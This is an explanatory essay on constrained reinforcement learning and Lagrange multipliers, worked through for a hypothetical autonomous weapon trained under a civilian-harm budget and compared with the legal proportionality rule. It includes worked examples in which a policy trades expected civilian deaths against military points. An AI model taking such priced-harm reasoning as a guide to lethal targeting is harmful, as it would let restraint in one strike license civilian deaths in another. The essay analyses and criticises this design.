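# Pricing civilian harm with Lagrange multipliers, and the legal bar on offsetting one attack against another

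## What is the weapon trained to do, and what does the law ask of an attack?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a computer system to gain as much as possible of one thing while keeping another, on average, under a limit. A designer could use it to train a weapon that picks its own targets to maximize military advantage while limiting civilian harm. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, has a proportionality rule that compares the same two quantities. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. But the training limit applies to the average over many uses of force, while the rule applies to each attack, so a weapon could stay within its limit and still carry out attacks that the rule forbids.

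### Learning under a limit

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step it registers its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy over a very large number of trials so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one complete trial, from a starting state to the end of the task, such as a game of chess or a single drone flight.

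Mathematicians describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, and a limit on it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999, and *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) calls it the "de-facto standard" for learning under constraints. With a single cost, the problem is

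$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step t, and d is the limit. The expected value, 𝔼, is the average over all the episodes the policy might go through, weighted by their probability.

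Because of the 𝔼, the constraint applies to the policy and not to any single run, so one episode can go far over d if others stay far enough under it. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with an instantaneous constraint, which requires the cost to stay under the limit at every step. Their examples include the torque on a robot's joints, the distance between a self-driving car and the nearest obstacle, and a drone's altitude. These hard limits are difficult to learn, and engineers often enforce them from outside with a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Limits on expected total cost are more flexible and are popular in research.

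Two further features of the mathematics look odd when the cost is a human life. Costs are discounted as well as rewards, so with γ at 0.99, a death at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a death at the start. A designer could avoid this by setting γ to 1 if every episode has a fixed end. The best policy may also have to be partly random, because randomly mixing actions can meet a limit exactly when every fixed choice would exceed it or fall short. A weapon following such a policy could strike on one occasion and hold fire on another, even if its sensors recorded the same data both times.

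### Reward and cost in a weapon

An engagement here is one occasion on which the system decides whether to apply force to a target. The reward might be a score for each target destroyed, based on its military worth, such as ten points for an air-defence radar and one for a supply truck, minus a deduction for ammunition used. The cost might be the number of civilians killed or injured in the simulated strike, plus damage to homes and other civilian property converted to the same scale. The limit d is then a harm budget, which caps the total or average expected civilian harm over many engagements. In the usual method, training turns this budget into a penalty on each unit of harm, called the Lagrange multiplier.

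The designer also has to decide what an episode is. If it is a patrol with forty engagements, harm adds up within each patrol, and the constraint applies to the average total over all the patrols that might occur. If it is a single engagement, the constraint still applies to an average, now over all the engagements that might occur, so the budget does not limit the harm in each one.

### The proportionality rule

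Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states the rule in two places. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack likely to kill civilians, injure them, damage civilian objects, or do some combination of these, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must not launch it if the expected harm would be excessive, and must call it off if this becomes apparent later. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, and in any event to minimise it, even if the harm would not be excessive.

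Incidental harm is the civilian death, injury or damage expected from an attack on a military objective. (Other rules ban attacks on civilians themselves, whatever the military advantage.) Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, reads this broadly. Disease counts as injury, and harm counts even if it arises through several steps, such as when a strike on a power station foreseeably stops water purification and people fall ill. The deaths of people whom the enemy uses as involuntary human shields also count. The deaths of prisoners whom the enemy executes in revenge for the attack do not, because they do not result from its physical effects. Unlike a discount factor, the rule does not give a harm less weight just because it comes later, though delay may make the harm less likely. A simulator that scored only deaths within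 the blast radius would leave out much of this, and the policy would learn from an underestimate of the harm that counts in law.

The advantage has to be military, so a political gain or a blow to civilian morale does not count. It must also be identifiable and flow directly from the attack. Gillard adds that its weight depends partly on how likely it is. This is hard to reconcile with a reward function that gives ten points for any radar. The advantage from destroying identical objects also changes with the wider military situation, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law.

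Neither the Protocol nor military manuals explain what "excessive" means. The ICRC's original draft used "proportionate", which some states would not accept. Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance has to be large before an attack breaks the rule. The threshold for criminal liability is higher. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, launching such an attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive". Lives and military advantage are hard to compare because they have no common unit, and Gillard accepts that neither can be measured with mathematical precision. She replies to those who think the task hopeless that commanders make this judgement constantly, and that human rights law also weighs unlike things, such as individual rights and national security. A training run leaves no such room for judgement, because its reward and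 cost functions need exact numbers before it starts.

An attack is judged on the information that the attacker has, or could reasonably be expected to have, before launching it. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, describes the standard as that of a reasonable military commander and excludes hindsight. A planning staff with a week to prepare is therefore expected to know more than a pilot with seconds to decide, and an attacker who has better information than could reasonably be expected must use it. So an attack may have been unlawful when it was launched even if it harmed nobody, or lawful even if it killed many people.

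The rule also binds states outside the treaty. The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, and many wars are civil wars, to which the Protocol does not apply. But Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude that state practice has made the rule part of customary international law, which binds states without their signature, and that it applies in both international and non-international conflicts. Gillard reports general agreement on this. It is less clear whether the customary rule matches the Protocol's wording exactly, and some lawyers think it is broader.

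### An average beside a test of each attack

Both halves of the problem use the word "expected", and they use it differently. In $J_C$ it refers to an average over every situation the policy might meet. In the proportionality rule it refers to one attack, in the light of what the attacker knows or ought to know about that attack. The two ideas are close as long as only a single attack is in view: Gillard gives less weight to harm that is less likely, much as an expected value does. They part when the average runs across attacks. On her account the rule weighs the incidental harm expected from a specific attack against the advantage anticipated from "that same attack". Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes it as an "absolute ceiling" on the harm to expect from an attack. The height of that ceiling depends on the advantage at stake. (Lawyers disagree about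 what counts as one attack, and several connected strikes may sometimes count together.)

Suppose the harm budget d allows an average of 0.1 expected civilian deaths per engagement, and each engagement is a separate attack. Over ten engagements, one policy causes 0.1 expected deaths each time, while another causes none in the first nine and one in the tenth. Both meet the budget exactly, but the rule requires the tenth attack to be judged separately. One expected death may not be excessive if the target is a radar that guards a whole region, but it may well be if the target is an empty truck. The nine harmless engagements do not make the tenth attack lawful. A small enough budget would also exclude many attacks that the rule permits, because d is fixed while the legal ceiling varies from attack to attack.

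Among policies that meet the budget d, the constrained problem ranks by reward alone, so a policy that earns slightly more reward will beat one that would spare many more civilians. The duty in Article 57 to minimise harm does not stop at a threshold, although it extends only to what is feasible.

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) addresses a similar problem in engineering, where a robot has to catch a tumbling object and steady it. The robot must not exceed the force limit at contact and compensate afterwards, because one excessive force can break the object or knock it out of reach. The requirement for a commander is stricter. The ICRC holds that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must make sure beforehand that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its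 operation. It also holds that people cannot delegate this assessment to a machine. Even a very low average level of harm would not assure a commander that every strike will be lawful.

### How far the case is hypothetical

Autonomous weapons already exist. The ICRC defines them as weapons that, once activated by a person, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. They need not use machine learning or any other artificial intelligence, and a landmine is a crude example. Other examples are the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until a target appears. The ICRC reports in its position paper that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in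 place. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC calls their humanitarian consequences unacceptable.

The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, as militaries invest in swarms, in AI for targeting and in a wider range of targets. It wants a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. Expected harm there would be close to zero, so a harm budget would have little to distribute. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, takes a more permissive view. It points to decades of use at sea and to the wide range of increasingly autonomous systems in the war in Ukraine, and argues that the law regulates how armed forces use weapons more than the weapons themselves. For example, using an anti-tank weapon that might mistake construction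 vehicles for armour could still be lawful if destroying the tanks matters enough and no more discriminate weapon is available. A harm budget would matter more in that kind of setting. States have not settled the matter by treaty. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

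A single search of one preprint server turned up no weapon trained with a harm budget, and the applications that Kushwaha and colleagues discuss are in driving, robotics, civilian drones and medicine. The search is weak evidence that no such weapon exists, particularly as armed forces often classify the details of how they apply the proportionality rule, an obstacle Gillard met in her own research. The training method and autonomous weapons both exist, but their combination is hypothetical as far as this limited public evidence shows.

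## How does a limit on average harm become a price?

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single score, so they can't directly handle a separate limit on harm. The usual solution is to subtract a penalty for harm from the score and adjust the penalty during training until the policy meets the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train a policy under constraints.

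### The Lagrangian

The combined score is the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the policy that maximizes L also maximizes $J_R - \lambda J_C$. This is just the expected total of r − λc, so any standard algorithm can train on r − λc as if it were an ordinary reward. If λ is 2, a strike worth 10 points with 3 expected civilian deaths scores 4. A strike of the same worth with 6 expected deaths scores −2, which is worse than the zero for holding fire.

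Suppose we choose λ for each policy to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, $J_C - d$ is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy stays within the budget, L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves L equal to $J_R$. So a policy that maximizes L under this choice of λ earns as much reward as possible within the budget, which is the original constrained problem.

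In practice the search runs in the opposite order. For each λ, training looks for the policy that maximizes L, and then it looks for the λ at which this maximum is smallest. This is called the dual problem. Ideally, the solution is a saddle point, a pair (π\*, λ\*) at which no other policy raises L and no other multiplier lowers it. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, compares λ to a knob that can be turned until the policy that maximizes L uses exactly the permitted amount. That policy then solves the constrained problem. To see why, note that any other policy π within the budget has $J_R(\pi) \le L(\pi,\lambda^*)$, because the penalty term cannot be negative for it. Since π\* maximizes L at λ\*, $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$. And since π\* uses the budget exactly, $L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) = J_R(\pi^*)$, so $J_R(\pi) \le J_R(\pi^*)$.

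### Why the multiplier is a shadow price

Let P(d) be the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve within budget d. Now change the budget by a small amount δ. Every policy that meets the new budget satisfies

$$J_R(\pi) = L(\pi,\lambda^*) + \lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big) \le P(d) + \lambda^*\delta,$$

because $L(\pi,\lambda^*)$ is at most P(d) and $J_C(\pi) - d$ is at most δ. A larger budget therefore raises the best achievable reward by at most λ\*δ, and a budget smaller by the same amount lowers it by at least that much. If P has a definite slope at d, the slope has to be λ\*:

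$$P'(d) = \lambda^*.$$

Where P has a kink, a range of multipliers works. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a firm with limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit, which equals the extra profit from using it. For the weapon, permitted civilian harm takes the place of the raw material, and its shadow price is measured in points of military advantage per unit of harm.

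The price depends on the budget, as an example adapted from the textbook appendix shows. The original example is about sharing out network capacity. Suppose a weapon operates in two sectors, and the advantage it can gain is 15 ln x₁ + 5 ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the expected harm in each sector. The logarithms mean that each further unit of harm in a sector adds less advantage than the one before. With a total budget of 10, the best split is 7.5 and 2.5, and the price, λ\*, is 2. Raising the budget to 11 adds about 1.9 points of advantage, close to the 2 expected from the price. If the budget doubles to 20, λ\* falls to 1. The penalty for harming a civilian has halved because more harm is permitted, even though the targets and the civilians are the same.

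The price can also be zero. At the optimum,

$$\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0,$$

a condition known as complementary slackness. Either the policy uses the whole budget or λ\* is zero, just as the firm would pay nothing for more of a material it already has left over. Suppose the policy that gains the most advantage with no limit at all causes 18 units of expected harm, and the budget is 25. The limit then makes no difference, and the score r − λc reduces to r. Given two equally valuable strikes, one expected to kill three civilians and one expected to kill none, training has no reason to favour the second.

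Military planners have used multipliers as prices for decades, but on scarce weapons rather than civilian harm. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) showed that the method does not need smooth functions. Everett wrote it at a weapons evaluation division in Washington, and thought the method particularly well suited to dividing limited resources among independent activities. QUICK, a later US military program, used multipliers to generate plans for global nuclear war. According to its manual, *The CCTC Quick-reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK)* (Sanders, Maykrantz and Herron, 1978), the program maximized the destruction of targets minus a multiplier times the number of weapons. It recomputed its multipliers after every so many targets by comparing the rate at which it was allocating weapons with the rate the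 stockpile allowed. This calculation did not treat civilian lives as something to economise on.

### When the priced problem has the same answer

For many optimization problems, the dual gives only an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The difference is called the duality gap, and if there is one, no single price reproduces the constrained solution. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero under two conditions, even though reward and cost depend on the policy in a non-convex way. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must stay strictly under the limit (Slater's condition). A weapon that never fires causes no incidental harm, so any harm budget above zero satisfies Slater's condition. With a budget of exactly zero, no policy can be strictly under the limit, so the theorem does not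 apply.

The main step of the proof is to show that P is concave, meaning that each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. If a coin toss at the start of each episode chooses between the best policy for a budget of 10 and the best policy for a budget of 30, average harm is at most 20 and average reward is halfway between the rewards of the two policies. The best policy for a budget of 20 must therefore do at least as well. Paternain and colleagues show that a single policy can achieve the same averages without the coin. The argument works only if the constraint applies to an average, because expected harm can still be 30 whenever the coin picks the policy with the larger budget.

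A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, so some gap remains. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. The bound also grows with the multiplier, so the guarantee is weaker where tightening the budget slightly is very restrictive. Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in the literature output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so these networks are generally not flexible enough for the bound to be tight.

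The gap can also reappear if the designer does not trust the simulator. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem in which the policy must meet its limit for a range of possible transition probabilities, and finds a gap that vanishes only when the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for a weapon because its designer can hardly know how civilians will move in a war that has not started.

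Even with no duality gap, the right price may not determine the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in region A, at least a third in region B, and as much of the rest as possible in region C. The multipliers act as bonuses for being in A and B. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, the best policy is to stay in that region forever. If both are below 1, the robot visits C too often. At the optimum both are exactly 1, so every region gives the same reward and all policies tie, including one that never leaves A. Similarly, under a harm budget, a policy that makes extra strikes can tie at λ\* with one that does not, because the extra advantage exactly equals the price of the extra harm, even if only one of the two policies is within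 the budget.

### How training adjusts the price

The standard method updates the multiplier after each batch of simulated episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Here $J_C$ is the average harm measured in the batch and η is a small step size. The price λ rises when $J_C$ is above the limit d and falls when $J_C$ is below it, but never goes below zero. The table shows three batches with d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0.

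| Batch | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | +0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

Between updates, training improves the policy on r − λc at the current λ. In the third batch the cost is already under the limit, yet λ is as high as it was after the first. Three more batches at a cost of 20 would bring it back to zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that λ records how much earlier batches have missed the limit by. Because λ cannot fall below zero, a run of low-cost batches can build up only limited credit.

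This delay causes the method's best-known problem, oscillation. The price keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast, so it may be far too high by the time it stops. The policy then becomes overcautious, the price slowly falls, and the cost rises past the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. The standard update is a form of integral control, which responds only to accumulated error. A larger step size made the swings smaller but eventually reduced reward, because the price began to jump between extremes. Their remedy, PID control, damped most of the oscillation by adding one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to a rising cost.

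Training can also go wrong in other ways. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that a high starting multiplier or step size can lead to low reward, while a low starting multiplier or step size can lead to violations. *SHAPO* (2026) also reports that the balance between safety and reward depends on the multiplier's starting value. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a second network predicted future cost, and training favoured actions with low predicted cost. Nothing stopped the predictions from going below zero, and they reached about −800 when the true figure had to lie between 0 and 100. Reward collapsed. In a weapon, this would amount to predicting that a strike will cause negative harm. Flooring the predictions at zero fixed the problem. The same experiments capped the multiplier at 100, but if the true shadow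 price is above the cap, the penalty is too weak to enforce the budget.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method makes a policy safe only in the long run and guarantees little about the policies produced during training. Policies that exceed the limit hurt nobody in a simulator, but they matter if the weapon keeps learning in the field or if the designer stops training while the policy is over the limit. In the example of the robot and the regions, the policy keeps switching between extremes as the multipliers rise and fall, and only the average over time meets the requirements. A policy frozen at any one step could be well over the limit.

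Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training and giving the policy their current values as an input. This is sensible for a robot on patrol. In a weapon built this way, the penalty for harm would fall after a run of harmless engagements, so the system could permit an attack because earlier ones had caused no harm.

### What happened when researchers varied the multiplier

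Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of the multiplier λ matters. They used eight standard simulated tasks. In four, a robot moves around a plane, and the limit applies to touching hazards or entering forbidden areas. In the other four, a robot walks or runs, and the limit applies to going too fast. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. At two limits per task, they compared the best fixed multiplier with the standard update and with PID control. They ran each setup ten times, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

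Raising λ lowered both cost and return (the total reward) in nearly every case, as the theory predicts. But the λ that met a given limit differed widely between tasks, and results for the same λ varied a good deal between repetitions. The next table gives the average cost at the end of training under a limit of 25, which they applied to all eight tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a more recent benchmark, also uses 25 as its threshold for calling a policy safe.

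| Task | Best fixed λ | Standard update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 4.75 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.48 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| PointButton1 | 14.11 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| PointPush1 | 28.05 | 25.35 | 20.36 |
| Hopper | 6.31 | 24.54 | 26.56 |
| Walker2d | 2.96 | 22.64 | 29.82 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.82 | 22.26 | 16.76 |
| Ant | 0.52 | 27.75 | 18.60 |

On PointGoal1, no method met the limit. Across all tasks and both limits, the standard update exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 comparisons, and the other two methods did so in 7 each. Most of the standard update's misses were small, but PID control on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10 ended at 27.47. Staying far below the limit could also hurt performance. In the Ant task, the fixed multiplier kept cost to 0.52 but had an average return of −2,602, compared with 3,387 for the standard update. Since these figures are averages over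 ten runs, a method that met the limit on average could still produce individual policies that did not. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they want to meet. They tested mainly one learning algorithm and one setting of PID control, so the exact ranking of methods may differ on other systems.

They also plotted the return against the cost of the trained policies. The slope of this curve estimates the shadow price, which is the return gained per extra unit of allowed cost. On PointCircle1 the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond, so raising the limit from 10 to 100 would take the shadow price from high to almost zero. Hopper's curve was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. A true frontier cannot steepen again, because P is concave, so either some of the trained policies fell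 short of the best achievable or the smoothing distorted the curve. Outside textbook problems, then, the multiplier found in training is only a rough guide to the real shadow price.

### What the multiplier measures

λ measures how much advantage a slightly larger harm budget would gain, given the targets and civilians in the simulator. Its units are points of advantage per unit of harm, but nobody sets it as an exchange rate between the two. λ will be high if the simulated battlefield is full of valuable targets close to homes, and may be zero if most targets stand in open desert. The same death can therefore carry a heavy penalty in one training run and none in another, even with identical budgets.

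The multiplier also depends on how the designer scales the reward. Stooke and colleagues note that if every reward is ten times larger, the best policy stays the same but the optimal multiplier is ten times larger. To make multipliers comparable, they rescale the two parts of each training step so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. Spoor and colleagues do the same, so the multipliers in their range of 0.1 to 10 are not raw prices. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used fixed multipliers of 0.3 in three simulated environments, 1 in a fourth and 10 in a fifth. Each was the value with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return, so the choice was based on performance and not on how much avoiding harm is worth.

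People do make value judgements elsewhere in the design, when they set the reward points, the scale of harm and the budget. Paternain and colleagues show that constraints and fixed penalties give the same set of best trade-offs, so a designer who accepts a budget of 25 has arguably accepted the price that goes with it. But they also stress that the relationship between budget and price is not simple, and the designer usually cannot work out the price before training. A careful designer could look at λ afterwards, decide that it is too low a price for a life, and tighten the budget. That would be a judgement about what a life is worth, at least for that simulator and that scale of points. Without that judgement, a multiplier of 2 means only that permitting one more expected death would have gained about two more points.

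## How does restraint in one engagement make room for harm in another?

A harm budget connects engagements that may otherwise be unrelated. If a weapon causes less harm in one of them, more of the budget is left for the rest, and the price of harm falls. The weapon may then make a strike that the higher price would have ruled out, even though the target and the civilians near it are the same.

### Four strikes and a budget of ten deaths

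Suppose a weapon on patrol can make four strikes, and its budget allows 10 expected civilian deaths in total.

| Strike | Advantage (points) | Expected deaths | Points per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Together the four strikes would cause 14 expected deaths, which exceeds the limit of 10. The best policy is to start with the strikes that yield the most advantage per death. A, B and C give 31 points for 6 deaths. D would cause another 8 deaths, but the limit allows only 4 more, so the best policy is to carry out D half the time. On average this adds 4 points and 4 deaths, for a total of 35 points and 10 deaths.

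The shadow price is 1 point per death, because any extra budget would go towards making D more often. At this price, the score r − λc is 9 for A, 10 for B, 6 for C and 0 for D. These scores add up to 25. Adding λd = 10 gives 35, the most any policy could gain within the budget, so the policy cannot be improved.

Now suppose that precautions, such as delaying a strike until a nearby market has closed or using a smaller warhead, cut the expected deaths at B and C to zero. The four strikes together now cause 9 expected deaths, which is less than the budget. The price therefore falls to zero, and the policy carries out D every time, although nothing about D has changed. Expected deaths fall by five at B and C but rise from 4 to 8 at D, so the total falls by only one.

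By contrast, a test applied to each strike separately might require at least 2 points of advantage per expected death. (The number is only an illustration, since the law sets no such rate.) A, B and C pass this test and D fails, with or without the precautions.

| | Budget of 10, before | Budget of 10, after | Test of each strike, before | Test of each strike, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the weapon makes D | Half the time | Always | Never | Never |
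| Total advantage | 35 | 39 | 31 | 31 |
| Total expected deaths | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Under the separate test, all five of the people spared at B and C count as a reduction in the total.

The separate test requires 2 points of advantage per death, which is the same as requiring r − 2c, the Lagrangian score with λ fixed at 2, to be at least zero. Someone who prefers this test to the budget has therefore already accepted multiplying deaths by a number and subtracting them from advantage, but can still object to how the budget sets that number. Setting the threshold at 2 also guarantees that D fails. With a threshold of half a point per death, D would pass both before and after the precautions, and the budget would have blocked an acceptable strike half the time before them. The example shows that whether the budget allows D depends on B and C. It does not show whether D is lawful, which depends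 on what the target is worth against eight lives.

A smaller budget can keep D out, but it may stop working when conditions change. With a limit of 6 deaths, the policy makes attacks A, B and C and never D. After the precautions, A uses only 1 of the 6, and the policy makes D five times out of eight. To keep D out, the designer would have to cut the budget to 1 when the precautions took effect, and adjust it again whenever anything else changed.

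### Separate decisions at a shared price

Once the price is fixed, the policy no longer has to compare strikes with each other. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the weapon makes strike i and 0 if it holds fire. Then

$$\max_{x}\sum_i (r_i-\lambda c_i)\,x_i \;=\; \sum_i \max(0,\; r_i-\lambda c_i).$$

The left side is the best score over all combinations of strikes. The right side is the score from deciding on each strike separately. The two are equal as long as no strike affects the advantage or harm of another, so the weapon can get the best score by striking whenever the advantage is greater than λ times the harm.

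Everett showed this for any problem that divides into independent "cells" whose payoffs add up. In military uses, a cell might be a supply route, a battlefield or an individual target, according to *A Generalized Lagrange-Multiplier Method for Constrained Matrix Games*. *The NMCSSC Quick-Reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK)* (Hardiman, Sarassas and colleagues, 1972), an earlier manual for the nuclear planning program, explains that the method let QUICK assign weapons one target at a time. It describes the price of a weapon as the minimum target value the weapon must destroy to justify its use. Likewise, λc is the minimum advantage that justifies a strike with expected harm c.

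This looks much like a proportionality test. The weapon compares the advantage of one strike with the harm of that same strike, and holds fire if the harm is too great relative to the advantage. An engineer could fairly say that no offsetting takes place at the moment of decision, because the weapon needs no information about B and C when it reaches D.

But B and C have already affected λ. Hardiman and colleagues explain the equivalent effect for weapons. A bomb used on one target is not available for another, so otherwise independent targets interact, and the price represents this. That interaction is physical, whereas for civilian harm the budget creates it. Killing two people at B does not use up anything the weapon needs at D, and sparing them does not make D less harmful.

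The separation also fails if one engagement affects the next. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) explains that the policy compares individual actions using estimates of reward and cost that include what follows each action. A strike on a radar might kill eight civilians but let the weapon fly more slowly afterwards and avoid nine deaths in later strikes. Its estimated cost, compared with holding fire, would be −1, so a penalty on harm would count in its favour and a higher λ would make it more attractive. Lower harm in later engagements would offset higher harm in this one, even though the price had not changed.

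The usual guarantee for the multiplier involves a similar cancellation. In the standard update, λ rises by at least η times the excess cost of each batch, where η is the step size. Adding up K batches gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C^{(k)}-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

The average excess over the limit is at most the total rise in λ divided by ηK. In the earlier example of three batches with costs of 40, 30 and 20, both quantities equal 5. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for its own method. If λ grows more slowly than the number of updates, the bound shrinks towards zero and the long-run average meets the limit. But batches below the limit offset batches above it, and the paper notes that its result does not bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit.

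Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate this with a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. The multiplier update uses only the average, so it would respond in exactly the same way to a policy that cost 10 every time. (They also found very costly worst episodes in policies that they trained.)

### The same strike, half the time

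Before the precautions, the policy makes D on half of the occasions when it could. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, explain why such a result is typical. They proved that, if a single limit on average cost can be met, the highest long-run average reward within that limit comes from either a fixed rule or a mixture of two fixed rules, with a coin that may be biased choosing between them at each step. Here the two rules are "A, B and C" and "all four", and the coin is fair.

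Without the coin, no price would use the budget of 10 deaths exactly. At any price between 1 and 3, the weapon makes strikes A, B and C, which cause 6 deaths. At any price below 1, it makes all four strikes, which cause 14. Everett called ranges like the one between 6 and 14 "gaps", in a passage that Hardiman and colleagues reprint in their manual. If the weapon must either make or skip each strike, the best it can do within the budget is A, B and C, which leaves 4 deaths unused, and the coin's only purpose is to use them.

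In *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) read fractional solutions as probabilities. They recommend including randomised strategies from the start if these have a "legitimate and acceptable interpretation". Using a pattern half the time has a clear meaning in one application they mention, choosing patterns for cutting up material. It is harder to interpret for D, where a coin toss would decide whether to strike. The expected number of deaths is 4 before the toss and 8 once the coin favours the strike, though the attacker has learned nothing new about the target or the people around it. If eight deaths are excessive for 8 points of advantage, they are excessive every time the weapon fires, and if they are not, the coin toss prevents a proportionate attack half the time.

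Randomness is a small part of the problem, though. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that a policy with K limits on long-run average cost never needs to randomise in more than K states, so a policy with a single harm budget needs to randomise in one state at most. With one limit, the designer can avoid randomising altogether by using a round-robin policy, which switches between actions according to what it has done before. A weapon could make every second D-type strike, for example. It would then fire at the second target because it had held fire at the first, which is a clear case of offsetting. Banning both randomising and turn-taking would still not prevent offsetting, because after the precautions at B and C, the policy makes D every time without using either.

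### Offsetting against things that never happen

The constraint averages deaths over the scenarios in the simulator, which may differ from those the weapon meets in the field. Suppose the designer sets the budget at 2.5 deaths per engagement, which is the same total of 10 for four engagements. The designer then adds two training scenarios with targets in empty desert, perhaps to make the weapon reliable over more kinds of terrain. The total allowed rises to 15 deaths, enough for all four original strikes even without precautions at B and C, so the price falls to zero and the policy always carries out D. If the weapon is then used where all the targets are like A to D, it causes an average of 3.5 deaths per engagement, even though it met the limit of 2.5 in training.

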